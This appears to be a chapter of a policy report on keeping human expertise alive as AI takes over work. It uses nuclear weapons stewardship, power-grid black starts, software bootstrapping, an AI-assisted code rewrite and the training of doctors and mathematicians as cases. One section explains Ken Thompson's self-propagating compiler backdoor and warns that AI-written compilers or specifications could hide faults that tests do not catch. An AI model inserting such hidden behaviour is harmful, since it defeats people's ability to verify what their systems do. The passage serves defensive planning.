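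### The Stockpile Responsiveness Program

Refurbishing old weapons gives designers little practice in designing new ones. Congress set up the Stockpile Responsiveness Program to give them that practice. Its section of the U.S. Code requires the Department of Energy to "continually exercise" every capability needed to conceive, design, certify, produce and deploy a nuclear weapon, and to do so without nuclear explosive tests.

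The law requires the department to pass on knowledge, skills and "direct experience" from one generation of designers and engineers to the next, so lectures and archives alone are not enough. The department must demonstrate its abilities by means such as prototypes, flight tests and plans for certifying a weapon, and it must practice working with the Department of Defense. It must also stay able to build prototypes of other countries' weapons if the intelligence agencies need them, which would give designers problems that their own stockpile doesn't present.

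In December 2025 Congress changed two of these duties. The department must now give its demonstrations continually rather than periodically, and they can include demonstrations of integrated systems. But Congress replaced an explicit duty to reduce the time and cost of reaching a prototype with a duty to develop technologies that have the potential to reduce them. The new duty is easier to satisfy, because the department can meet it even if no project becomes faster or cheaper.

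Outsiders cannot easily follow the programme's funding or judge its results. NNSA has to report the programme's status and its funding needs for the next five years to Congress, but the overview in the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists six research subprogrammes and the Responsiveness Program is not among them. The list does include Rapid and Advanced Capabilities, which designs, prototypes and tests new systems for the military to adopt. Congress authorised it in the same section of the December 2025 act that rewrote the Responsiveness Program's duties. Designers may get more practice from projects intended for use, but exercises meant only for training could be the first to be cut when a real project runs late. NNSA cut the Fogbank pilot plant for the same reason in 2003.

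### Current budgets

The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) puts NNSA's fiscal year 2026 budget at $25.40 billion, including $20.38 billion for weapons. For 2027, the agency requested $32.80 billion, including $27.44 billion for weapons. A 2025 law provides another $3.89 billion, most of which NNSA planned to commit in 2026.

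| Weapons spending, in billions of dollars | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining and modernising warheads | 5.91 | 6.46 |
| Modernising production | 5.33 | 8.79 |
| Research, design and assessment | 3.31 | 4.57 |
| Buildings and operations | 3.35 | 4.76 |
| Academic programmes | 0.10 | 0 |
| Transport, security, computing and pensions | 2.39 | 2.87 |
| **Total** | **20.38** | **27.44** |

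By mid-July 2026 Congress had not settled the 2027 figures. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would give NNSA $27.07 billion in all, well below the request but above the 2026 level.

These totals all cover more than the cost of keeping expertise. The programme employs about 60,000 contract workers, and much of the money goes to warheads, buildings and guards that the country would need in any case. The research line comes closest, but it also covers supercomputers and lasers. The number of experts would be a better measure. The law requires NNSA to tell Congress every two years how many scientists, engineers and technicians it needs in each discipline, and where it is short.

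Academic programmes, the smallest line in the table, may matter most to the supply of experts. The Department of Energy proposed cutting their funding from $100 million to nothing in 2027, then restoring it to $26 million in 2028 and $66 million by 2030. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would authorise more than the request. The $100 million is about half a percent of the 2026 weapons budget, and losing it would not weaken any warhead next year. But if fewer students enter the field as a result, the laboratories will have fewer candidates to hire in the 2030s.

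### Whether stewardship has worked

Supporters of stewardship usually argue that scientists now understand the weapons better than they did during the testing era. Budil calls simulation checked against old tests and precise experiments "exceptionally effective", because it has let the laboratories maintain and modernise the stockpile without another underground test. The laboratories have also learned a great deal about the old tests through this work, and can now analyse the data with better tools.

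The summary of the same volume is much more critical. It says that after the Cold War the government reshaped the weapons enterprise to maintain existing weapons rather than renewing it to design and produce new ones at scale, and that the enterprise has long been less agile than national leaders wanted. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, writes that the Cold War enterprise was larger and could design and produce weapons quickly.

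These judgements are about different abilities, so they do not contradict each other. The laboratories have kept practising assessment every year and remain confident in it. They stopped making many materials and parts, and have had to relearn how to make them each time. Fogbank was one case. In another, NNSA could not make a substitute for a plastic in the B61 bomb, so it took the original material out of decommissioned bombs. In 2020 a GAO director told Congress that future weapons would need explosives that NNSA had not produced at scale since 1993.

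People who oppose new weapons read the Fogbank case differently. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected to a 2009 newspaper report that treated the delay as proof of eroding expertise, because GAO had mostly described poor management. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that NNSA was able to make Fogbank again once it gave the problem some emphasis, so existing programmes are good enough and the country needs no replacement warheads. GAO's findings support the point about management, but a better-run project would still have had to spend about two years relearning a process that the plant had used in the 1980s.

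Both sides of this argument have an interest in the answer, since the laboratory directors are asking for money and new work and their critics want fewer weapons. It is difficult for anyone else to settle the matter because the data that would show how well the laboratories understand the weapons are classified. An explosive test would provide the most direct evidence, but the purpose of stewardship is to avoid such tests.

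The skills needed to conduct a nuclear test are also at risk. The law requires NNSA to list them, report how ready they are and estimate how long it would need to carry out a test if the President ordered one. But listing skills doesn't give people practice in using them, and the 2027 budget request has no line for nuclear testing, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).

New weapons will provide a better test of design and production. A variant of the B61 gives some reason for optimism. Hoagland reported in 2025 that NNSA expected to produce the first one almost a year early because it could use production lines that were already running. The W93, a new submarine warhead, is a harder case. Williams (2026), the head of NNSA, told Congress that production is due to start in the mid-2030s. The last new US design to enter service was the W88 in 1989, so a designer who was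 30 then will be 76 in 2035. Officials have said that the W93 will draw on designs that the country tested before 1992. This makes the task safer, but it also means that even the W93 will not exercise all of the old skills.

### How far the laboratories rely on AI

The laboratories were only beginning to use AI in this work when Budil wrote in 2025. Livermore and a factory in Kansas City were developing AI-driven controls for printing polymer parts. Budil also expected AI to organise the laboratories' records, find precedents for design problems and act as a "digital expert" that new staff could learn from. Experienced staff would use the same tool as a "digital coworker" to search past work and suggest approaches. Early efforts were under way, but much of the laboratories' work was still done on paper. Budil wrote that human expertise remains essential.

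A digital expert would help with an archive like that of Rocky Flats, where somebody had to remember that a set of experiments existed before anyone looked for it. It could not have found the Fogbank impurity in the records, because the original makers had not recorded its importance. It might also change how new designers learn. If they ask an AI instead of an older colleague, they may get faster answers but less practice at working them out, and the laboratories would need to test what the designers can do without it. Stewardship's rules on skills date from before this problem, and the duties Congress has set for the Responsiveness Program do not require anyone to exercise those skills without AI.

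### What carries over to skills that AI displaces

Several arrangements from nuclear stockpile stewardship would suit a reserve of people who can do work that AI has taken over. A law can make preserving skills a duty in itself, and require managers to count the people who have them and report shortages. A second team with full access to the data can check the first team's work, provided someone is required to act on its findings. Real projects, even small ones, keep people practised in more stages of the work than exercises alone. An organisation that closes a line of work should expect to need both its records and its people, and should protect the budget for relearning from more urgent programmes.

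Stewardship has an important weakness as a precedent for a human reserve, which has to preserve people's ability to work unaided. Weapons scientists gave up explosive tests but gained far more powerful computers, and nobody asks them to work without them. Stewardship is good evidence that people can keep their judgement sharp for decades by practising on substitute tasks, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they could manage if their tools disappeared.

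The weapons also change slowly. A Los Alamos engineer can learn from a 1985 notebook because the part it describes is still in service, and the laboratories have had more than thirty years to study the same few designs. At the imaginary utility, by contrast, AI updates the control software several times a week. An engineer who studied the software thoroughly last year may no longer understand it, so the utility would have to keep renewing the knowledge of the people in its reserve as well as their skills.

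The US government is stewardship's only customer, and no commercial rival can win its business by dropping the experts. When Fogbank production failed, the Navy replaced ageing parts in its old warheads and waited, which a utility's customers or a software company's investors might not do. But with a single customer, one political decision can remove the staff. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 48* reports that in December 2025 Congress passed a defence act that included protection for NNSA's workers from DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting project.

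Secrecy makes the weapons programme's task harder, a problem most other professions would not face. NNSA could not hire people who had made Fogbank somewhere else, because nobody had. A hospital that loses its last radiologist able to read scans unaided can hire one from another hospital, at least until AI has displaced the skill everywhere. Most organisations can also measure how much skill they have kept. The utility can plant errors in its software every month and count how many its engineers catch, but the weapons laboratories have not run a nuclear test, the most direct check on whether they are right, since 1992.

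## Rebuilding a system without AI

An organisation that permanently loses its AI could have to remake something that once worked, as NNSA did with Fogbank. Good operators may not be able to help much. A dispatcher at the imaginary power utility knows that the control software waits 40 seconds before it reconnects a line after a fault. When running the network by hand, the dispatcher only has to wait the same 40 seconds. Somebody writing new control software has to know why the wait is 40 seconds, whether some lines need longer, and which other parts of the software rely on the delay.

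An AI-off drill ends when somebody turns the AI back on, but in a reconstruction exercise the old system is gone and the team has to build a replacement. The team finds out whether the documents are complete, whether it can get the parts, whether its tools work without AI, and whether its members have the right skills between them. It also has to work out an order in which to rebuild things. For example, a utility may need a simulator to test new control software, but the simulator may run on servers that the old control software managed.

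Nobody seems to have published an exercise of this kind for a system that AI built. The closest precedents come from nuclear weapons, electricity grids and open-source software.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory began to test whether people without secret information could design a credible nuclear weapon. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified US records, the laboratory gave the job to two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, but Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years. The experiment ended the following spring.

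The physicists could use published literature and the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because a committee member's facial expression might have revealed that they were on the right track. They recorded in their report what they had known about weapons beforehand and where secrets might have leaked to them. A reconstruction exercise needs similar precautions. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the team worked something out or picked it up from a colleague.

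Dobson and Selden concluded that their design was credible without a test. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at Livermore, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". There is little public evidence for this. The Nuclear Museum notes that some experts questioned the physicists' confidence, and censors have removed so much of the official critique that its objections are unclear.

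The result is also weak evidence of what average staff could do. Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. The three also had the advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible, but the utility's engineers would similarly know that their lost software had worked.

Two other features of the experiment matter for planning a rebuild. The physicists chose a harder type of weapon partly because it was a more interesting problem, although they acknowledged that a simpler one would have taken much less time. Reviewers pointed out that a government might have cared more about quick results. Designing the weapon was also cheaper than producing it would have been, since making the nuclear material would have required several hundred staff and plants costing about $60 million.

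### Restarting a power grid

Most power stations need electricity to run their own pumps, fans and controls, so after a total blackout they cannot restart without outside power. Grid operators plan for this with a "black start", in which a few designated generators start on their own, often with the help of a small diesel engine. Operators use these generators to energise a line to the next power station. They reconnect customers in small steps to keep supply and demand in balance, build up several islands of working network, and then join them.

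The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, requires transmission operators to have a restoration plan that names the generators they will rely on after a blackout. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) found weaknesses in these preparations. More than 150 designated generators had outages during a winter storm in December 2022, when they might have been needed to restore power. About half of the generators in NERC's survey could run on a second fuel, but few operators had tested starting on it. At least one generator had to start on gas before it could switch, so its second fuel would not help if gas was unavailable at startup.

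Gas and electricity also depend on each other. Many black-start generators burn gas, and some of the stations that pump gas through the pipelines need grid electricity. Several operators told NERC that people generally assume gas will keep flowing early in a blackout, but NERC found no analysis to support this. It recommends that electricity and gas companies trace each generator's supply route and write joint restoration plans.

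Operators may also have to restart the grid without the software they normally use to monitor and switch it. When staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2017) asked eight utilities about this, all eight said they could still carry out their restoration plans, though more slowly, by sending crews to substations and marking up paper diagrams. Most had never practised restoring the grid without this software, so their answers are mainly untested. The few that had practised it found things to fix, such as the forms on which crews record meter readings. The utilities also expected to need computer analysis more in the later stages, as the restored islands of the grid grew and joined.

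A separate FERC study distinguished testing a black-start generator, which the rules require, from testing whether it can energise the equipment that the restoration plan needs next. Utilities used test results to correct their restoration plans and computer models, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Federal study finds grid operators have sufficient blackstart resources*. The utility could make the same distinction in a software rebuild. Its engineers might get the new simulator to work, then discover that it cannot read the network data they need to test anything else.

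Black start is more useful for studying dependencies than for studying lost knowledge, because the generators and lines still exist and nobody has to design them again.

### Growing software from a readable seed

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into a binary, which a computer can run but people can hardly read. Reading the source is therefore not always enough to find a fault, as Thompson showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

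Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described altering a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed the alteration, so he described a second one that made the compiler detect when it was compiling a new version of itself and insert both alterations. After compiling this version once, Thompson could delete both alterations from the source. The source would then look clean, but every new version built with the altered compiler would still contain both.

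The utility would have a similar problem if it rebuilt its control software with a compiler that AI had written. Even if its engineers read every line of their own code, the compiled program could do something different from what the code specifies.

Programmers in the bootstrappable-builds movement address Thompson's problem by building their tools from a program small enough to read. In 2018 Guix, a free version of the Linux operating system, started from about 250 megabytes of ready-made binaries, which *Reduced Binary Seed Bootstrap* (2018) called next to impossible to inspect. By 2023, Guix could trace more than 22,000 software packages back to a seed of 357 bytes, as Janneke announced in *The Full-Source Bootstrap*.

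A person can check this seed because it has a text version, in which two digits stand for each byte and comments explain what the bytes do. The Guix manual shows that removing the comments and converting the digits reproduces the seed exactly. The seed builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds another, and so on up to a simple compiler. Programmers use that compiler to build an old version of GCC, a standard one, which they then use to build newer versions.

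The chain still had gaps in 2023. A 25-megabyte binary controlled the first steps, and the programmers had not yet dealt with the core of Linux. Getting that far from the 2018 version took about five years, even though all the source code was public. Janneke writes that GNU programmers, who wrote many of these tools, had largely solved the problem in the early 1990s, but much of the practice was later forgotten.

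Meanwhile, the tools had become harder to build. Since 2013, people have needed a C++ compiler to build GCC, which is a C++ compiler. Since 2018, they have needed Python to build a basic system library. Each change probably made sense for the people maintaining that tool, but together such changes removed the simple starting points.

### How much code people would have to rebuild

The utility's engineers would have far more than 357 bytes to read. Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig when its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI to translate it into another language, Rust. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the translation took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude working at once at the peak, and cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers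 who knew the code thoroughly would have needed about a year. The Rust version went into real use, and Willison (2026) found it in an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Sumner's estimate is probably low for a reconstruction exercise. Each of the three engineers would have to translate about 180,000 lines in the year, or roughly 800 every working day, which is conceivable only because they would have the working original to translate from. A team rebuilding from documents would also have to work out what the code should do.

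People would have trouble even reading code as fast as the AI wrote it. At its fastest, the AI wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. If an engineer could read and understand 200 lines an hour, one minute of that output would take six and a half hours to read.

The translation relied heavily on tests. Bun's test suite contains more than a million checks and is written in a language that works with both versions, so Sumner could run the same tests on the old and new code. When the full suite first ran on the Rust version, 972 test files failed, and the AI fixed the code until all of them passed. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objects in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that the same tests had missed many bugs in the old version. He therefore doubts that passing them shows that a million lines of code that people have not reviewed are reliable.

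Sumner read much of the code and other copies of Claude reviewed all of it, but they missed 19 new faults, which the team later found and fixed. One appeared only in the released program, because the Rust compiler left out a line that had worked during testing. Kelley is right that passing the tests was not enough, although 19 known faults is a small number for a program of this size.

People can also lose access to an AI soon after using it for a large project. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that US export controls made the model Sumner had used for the rewrite unavailable for a time. Bun's engineers were in a fairly good position because the translation closely follows code they already knew. If AI designs a system from the start, its owners have no earlier human version to go back to.

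### An exercise for an AI-written system

Because the utility's control software changes often, the organisers first have to freeze a specification of what the software must do as of one day. They store it with the equipment records and several months of recordings of the data the software received from the network and how it responded. They give the team half of the recordings and keep the rest for the final comparison.

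They then choose a minimum version. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that a civilisation recovering from catastrophe need not reproduce today's technologies. Likewise, a utility need not reproduce its current system. Its minimum version might show dispatchers the state of the network, open and close switches on command, and block any command that would overload a line. It would leave out the two million home batteries. A smaller goal can save a great deal of work. Sumner, for example, wrote the first version of Bun alone in a year, without AI.

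To keep AI out, the organisers can give the team offline computers and a fixed set of manuals, programming tools and software libraries. They should list any of these that AI wrote, and record whether the team could manage without them. The team should be allowed to read the code the AI wrote for the system if the utility owns it, because the utility would still have that code after losing the AI. If a vendor could take the code away, the team should work from the specification alone.

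The deadline depends on how long the utility can run its network by hand. If relief crews would make six months possible, the team has six months to rebuild the software, test it and train dispatchers to use it. A full exercise would be expensive, so the utility could begin with one component, such as the part that reconnects lines after a fault, and give four engineers six weeks to rebuild it. Multiplying the result to estimate the time for the whole system would leave out the work of connecting the components, which is a large part of the total.

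The organisers run the old and new software in a simulator with the recordings they kept back, and list every difference in behaviour. A difference may come from a mistake by the team, a fault in the AI's version, or a case that the specification does not cover. The organisers should add rare events that the recordings do not contain, such as a storm that disables two transformers at once. They should also test the finished program exactly as dispatchers would use it, since one of Bun's faults appeared only in that kind of use.

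Throughout the exercise, the team logs each piece of knowledge that it lacks. It sends any questions for outsiders to the organisers in writing, as the physicists did at Livermore, so that no help goes unrecorded. Part of the utility's log might look like this:

| What the team did not know | Time lost | How it got past the gap | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the software waits 40 seconds before reconnecting a line | 3 days | Asked a retired engineer | Add the reason to the specification |
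| How to read data from older substation devices | 2 weeks | Worked it out from recordings | Store the manufacturer's manual |
| Which program to start first after a shutdown | 1 day | Trial and error | Write and test a start-up order |
| How the software predicts demand on public holidays | Never solved | Left the prediction to dispatchers | Teach dispatchers a simple method |

Even a team that misses the deadline can produce a useful log, provided that the utility then makes the repairs.

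### Making a system easier to rebuild

Much of this work is easier if the utility prepares for it when commissioning the software. It could require a small core that does everything in the minimum version and runs without the rest. AI could add features around the core, but the core must never depend on them. An engineer who reads 200 lines an hour for six hours a day can finish 24,000 lines in 20 working days, so that might be a sensible limit on the core's size. Somebody would have to enforce the limit at every update, because GCC lost its simple starting point through ordinary updates.

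The specification should give reasons as well as rules. If a team knows why a rule requires a 40-second wait, it can choose a new delay when the equipment changes instead of just copying the old one. The tests should work with any version of the software, whatever language it is written in, as Bun's did.

Simple substitutes can fill in for parts that are too hard to rebuild quickly. Some utilities in FERC's study used spreadsheets to track spare generating capacity during a restart, and FERC suggests keeping a laminated copy in case the computers are down. A substitute only has to support the minimum service, so it can be much cruder than the AI's method.

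The utility also needs stored parts, including spare devices, old compilers and copies of software libraries. These can go out of date. The old version of GCC that helped the Guix programmers does not work with RISC-V, a newer type of processor, so they had to adapt a later version. If a vendor might withdraw the AI, the utility should also save the record of what the AI did. Frimpong's proposed checklist for withdrawing AI systems includes freezing the record of their decisions. A rebuilding team could use this record to work out how the lost system behaved.

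These measures have drawbacks. A core that people can read may run the network less efficiently than one that AI designs freely, and the utility has to maintain substitutes it hopes never to use.

### How a successful exercise can mislead

A team that rebuilds a system from an AI-written specification still relies on AI, even if it uses no AI tools. This is harmless if the specification is accurate, since the document remains available without the AI. But an AI may put the same mistake into the code, the specification and the tests, and the rebuilt software would then pass every test and still be wrong. Engineers should therefore check a sample of the specification against the equipment itself, as in a human-only review. They should also check stored data, since Frimpong warns that an AI's classifications can enter an organisation's records as facts and remain there after the AI is gone.

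People who remember the original system can also make the documents seem more complete than they are. A veteran may add the 40-second delay from memory without noticing that nobody wrote down the reason for it. To check for this, the utility could have two equally able teams rebuild the same component, one made up of veterans and the other of engineers who have never seen the software. If the newcomers take three times as long, the veterans are probably relying on a lot of necessary knowledge that was never written down.

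An exercise may use engineers who would be needed at the substations for the manual fallback in a real emergency. The team may also assume it can order parts or phone suppliers. NERC found that operators of black-start generators mostly rely on email and landlines to reach their backup fuel suppliers, and a large blackout could cut off both.

A pass applies only to the version the organisers froze. The utility could compare the current specification with the frozen one every few months and repeat the exercise for the components that have changed most.

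## Training new experts when AI does the beginners' work

Drills, human-only reviews and reconstruction exercises rely on people who are already experts. At the imaginary power utility, the 55-year-old dispatcher who once balanced the network by hand can take part in them for perhaps ten more years. The dispatcher's replacement will have to become an expert through training and junior jobs.

### How beginners become experts

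In most professions, beginners start with simple tasks, get feedback from more experienced colleagues, and take on more responsibility as they earn trust. Craig Joseph, a paediatrician, describes how this worked during his residency, when qualified doctors train in a specialty. Residents started with a blank sheet of paper and wrote down what they thought was wrong with a patient. A second-year resident, a third-year resident and finally a senior doctor then reviewed their reasoning.

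Simple tasks give beginners the experience they will need for harder ones. In an interview with Joseph in *Designing for Health*, Bimal Desai of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia points out that recognising asthma is fairly easy, but noticing when a child who seems to have asthma has something else is hard. Doctors learn to do that by seeing many children who do have asthma. Joseph recalls a family doctor who was alarmed by a child's loud wheezing and thought the child would need a breathing tube. Joseph had seen far more such children and knew that silence would have been more worrying, because it would have meant little air was moving.

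Rousse and Scapini use a model of skill in which novices follow explicit rules and experts respond to whole situations. A new nurse works through a checklist, while an experienced one notices a change in a patient's breathing or colour, often before the monitors register it. The psychologist Fernand Gobet objects that experts analyse and search for solutions more than this model implies. But he also holds that experts depend on a store of familiar patterns, which takes practice to build.

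### Why senior staff may not notice the problem

Supervisors often give beginners the work that AI learns to do first. In February 2026 the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that AI was like an early-career graduate student, good at searching the literature, formalising proofs and drafting papers. A supervisor with such a tool has less need to give those jobs to a real student.

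Experienced people can benefit from AI without losing much, because they formed their judgement before they started using it. In *AI made me a better doctor* (2026), an article in The Straits Times, the physician Rachael Bedard writes that she uses AI all the time in her practice but worries about what it does to her students and residents. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI a fantastic tool for a mathematician at his stage of career, and asks what the profession must protect before it is too late. An organisation's work may therefore improve for years while it is failing to train new experts.

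The training of new experts can fail because employers hire fewer beginners, or because the beginners they hire learn less. 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises Simar Bajaj and Joseph Sakran's argument about the second problem. Bajaj is a medical student at Stanford, and Sakran is a surgeon at Johns Hopkins. Trainees used to struggle to list a patient's possible diagnoses and learned from the ones they missed. Now they can ask OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, and get a nearly perfect list. Bajaj and Sakran think a doctor who has forgotten how to reason might learn again, but one who never learned might not.

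Cottingham (2026) describes a proposal by Liu and colleagues that distinguishes three problems. Medical students may not learn clinical reasoning, when to trust an AI's answer, or how to notice when they are unsure of their own. A student with either of the last two problems could know a great deal of medicine and still be poorly suited to checking an AI's work.

### What happens when intake halves

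Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts and 4 percent of them retire each year. It stays the same size as long as 40 new experts qualify annually. If only 20 qualify, the number of experts after *t* years is:

500 + 500 × 0.96^*t*

Twenty newcomers a year can sustain 500 experts, since 4 percent of them, or 20, leave each year. After 15 years the profession has 771 experts, and it keeps shrinking towards 500.

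This assumes that the number of people qualifying halves at once. If employers halve the number of beginners they take on, the number qualifying will fall later, because people already in training will continue to qualify.

| Years after employers halve their intake | Experts if training takes 5 years | Experts if training takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 908 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 832 | 908 |
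| 20 | 771 | 832 |
| 25 | 721 | 771 |

If training takes ten years, taking on fewer beginners doesn't reduce the number of experts for a decade. Even if employers notice in year 15 that the number has fallen by 9 percent and immediately go back to taking on 40 beginners a year, it still falls to 771 by year 25, because until then the new experts come from the smaller groups already in training.

Recovery is also slow. With 40 people qualifying each year, the shortfall halves only about every 17 years. To get back to 1,000 within ten years, the profession would need about 60 people to qualify each year, three times the recent number. It would also have fewer experts to teach them.

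The arithmetic is the same if employers keep hiring 40 beginners a year but half of them never learn to work without AI. The profession would still have 1,000 members, so staffing figures would not show the fall in the number who could work unaided, and only tests of unaided performance would reveal it.

### Whether employers are already hiring fewer beginners

The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 analysis of US payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They found that since generative AI came into wide use, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment of more experienced people in the same occupations held steady or grew, as one would expect if AI were replacing beginners' work in particular.

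Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic then cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for changes that affected a whole firm, so a firm that stopped hiring altogether should not distort their result. But firms under pressure may have cut junior programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI, which is harder to rule out. Rousse and Scapini call the early data "somewhat cloudy".

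Companies' own statements are weaker evidence. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, notes that Salesforce said AI had reduced some of its need to hire engineers and customer-service staff, and that Amazon's chief executive expected AI to shrink its corporate workforce. Rohde acknowledges that such examples don't prove that AI replaces workers one for one. Executives may also prefer to blame job cuts on AI rather than on poor sales. The wider job market has also been weak at times, which would make it harder for beginners to find work even without AI. US employers shed 92,000 jobs in February 2026.

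Rohde's explanation of how firms could make this mistake fits the delay in the example above. In this account, managers see plausible work from an AI and conclude that it has replaced the skill behind the work. They then hire fewer people, which saves money immediately. The problems come later, when something unusual breaks and too few people understand the system. Rohde offers no new data to test this theory.

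### How hospitals try to protect their trainees

Medicine has produced some of the most detailed proposals for protecting beginners, but few hospitals have published what they require. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health examines every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026).

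Vetting the hospital's own tools does not cover those on trainees' phones. According to Bajaj and Sakran, about two-thirds of US doctors use OpenEvidence. *US Medical Residencies Are Flying Blind on AI Training, National Survey* (2026) describes a survey of the people who run internal medicine residencies, which found that residents were adopting generative AI informally while formal teaching about it remained inconsistent. A hospital therefore also needs rules about when trainees may use AI, whoever supplies it.

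**AI-free training.** *No Struggle, No Mastery*, by Desai and two colleagues, proposes "AI-free zones" in which trainees have to work alone. Bajaj and Sakran want trainees to handle cases regularly without AI, and compare this to the FAA's advice that pilots sometimes fly by hand. Desai says nobody yet has evidence that the measures in his article are the best ones.

An AI-free period can also fail because of people outside it. A mathematician who answered a 2026 survey described a research group that had agreed to work on a problem with little help from AI. A visiting student heard about the problem and privately sent the head of the group an AI-generated proof. A hospital can avoid this by using old cases, since nobody is competing to solve them.

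Singh and colleagues list ways to keep people engaged in work that AI could do. One is to require trainees to handle a minimum number of cases unaided before they get access to the AI. The rule is easy to administer, but there is no agreed number. A total can also mislead, because a resident could treat 200 children without ever seeing a diabetic emergency.

Two trainees at Desai's hospital showed that its electronic record logs can be used to track which kinds of cases each resident has seen. Joseph suggests going further and assigning the next patient who might have diabetes to a resident who needs the experience. Residents could then be required to see a minimum number of each important kind of case.

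**Staged access.** A programme can make trainees pass a test instead of counting their cases. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests restricting access to AI until trainees have basic competence. Rehman (2026), in *Ambient AI in Residency Training*, applies the idea to software that drafts medical notes. Residents would first show that they can write good notes themselves, then use the software under supervision, and finally use it routinely.

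Delaying access means residents spend longer on paperwork. Rehman cites a pilot study in which such software saved residents more than two hours of paperwork a week, some of which they could have spent with patients. The study did not measure whether residents could still write good notes, so it cannot show whether staged access would be worth the extra paperwork. A test at the start would also miss any later loss of skill, so a programme would have to repeat it.

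**Committing to a judgement first.** This measure lets trainees use AI from the beginning, but only after recording their own answer. Desai gives the example of a child with pneumonia. Before the computer recommends an antibiotic, it could ask the resident which two bacteria are most worrying and which drug would treat them. Singh and colleagues report that the oil company Shell has a similar rule, which requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI on it.

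The evidence is better here than for the other measures, but it mostly concerns immediate decisions. Some research has found that committing to an answer first makes people less likely to over-rely on AI, although the pathologists who estimated tumour cells still gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's. It is unknown whether the habit builds skill over months. It might not if trainees type in the first thing they think of because the right answer is seconds away, so supervisors should review trainees' first answers as well as their final ones.

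**Paid places beyond current demand.** The first four measures improve what beginners learn, but none creates jobs for them. In the stock example, somebody would have to pay for 20 more places a year than employers want. If training takes five years, that means supporting 100 additional trainees at any time.

Few employers have a reason to train new experts on their own, since another firm can then hire them. The US nuclear laboratories keep weapons designers because the government pays for them. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) point out in *Mathematics of the Future* that donors endowed a noticeable share of mathematics posts specifically for academic mathematics, and that universities generally cannot use the money for anything else. Both arrangements show how to pay for experts whom the market might not employ, though neither was a response to AI.

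*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* surveyed lung specialists in ten countries and found broad support for protective measures against deskilling. But most respondents worked where AI was still rare, and the survey asked for opinions and did not test skill. A large teaching hospital could produce much better evidence by randomly assigning new residents to immediate or staged AI access, then testing both groups without AI a year later.

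### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics has changed faster than medicine. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. 凤凰网's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks and the proof is some 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The computer has confirmed the proof is correct, but people have not yet had time to understand it.

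Mathematicians therefore have less need than doctors to check whether the AI is right. They have to decide whether it matters that people understand the result, and how students will learn to understand such results if AI solves the problems they used to practise on.

*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 early-career mathematicians at nearly 60 institutions, which three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran between 17 September and 8 October. About 85 percent were graduate students and the rest were postdocs, researchers in temporary posts after a doctorate. Of those who answered the question, 69.9 percent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026)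 adds that 76.3 percent expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

These figures don't measure how many people will leave. Someone whose chance of staying fell from 90 to 85 percent counts the same as someone who has almost decided to quit. The survey spread through email lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check. On the other hand, almost all the answers came before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems.

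In written comments, respondents described how the early steps of a career are disappearing. One respondent's first paper began when an older student needed somebody to do simple but tedious calculations, which led to years of mentoring. AI could now do those calculations, but the respondent urged mathematicians to give such projects to students anyway. Another found that partial results, which are often what a beginner can manage, had become impossible to publish because somebody using AI might soon solve the whole problem.

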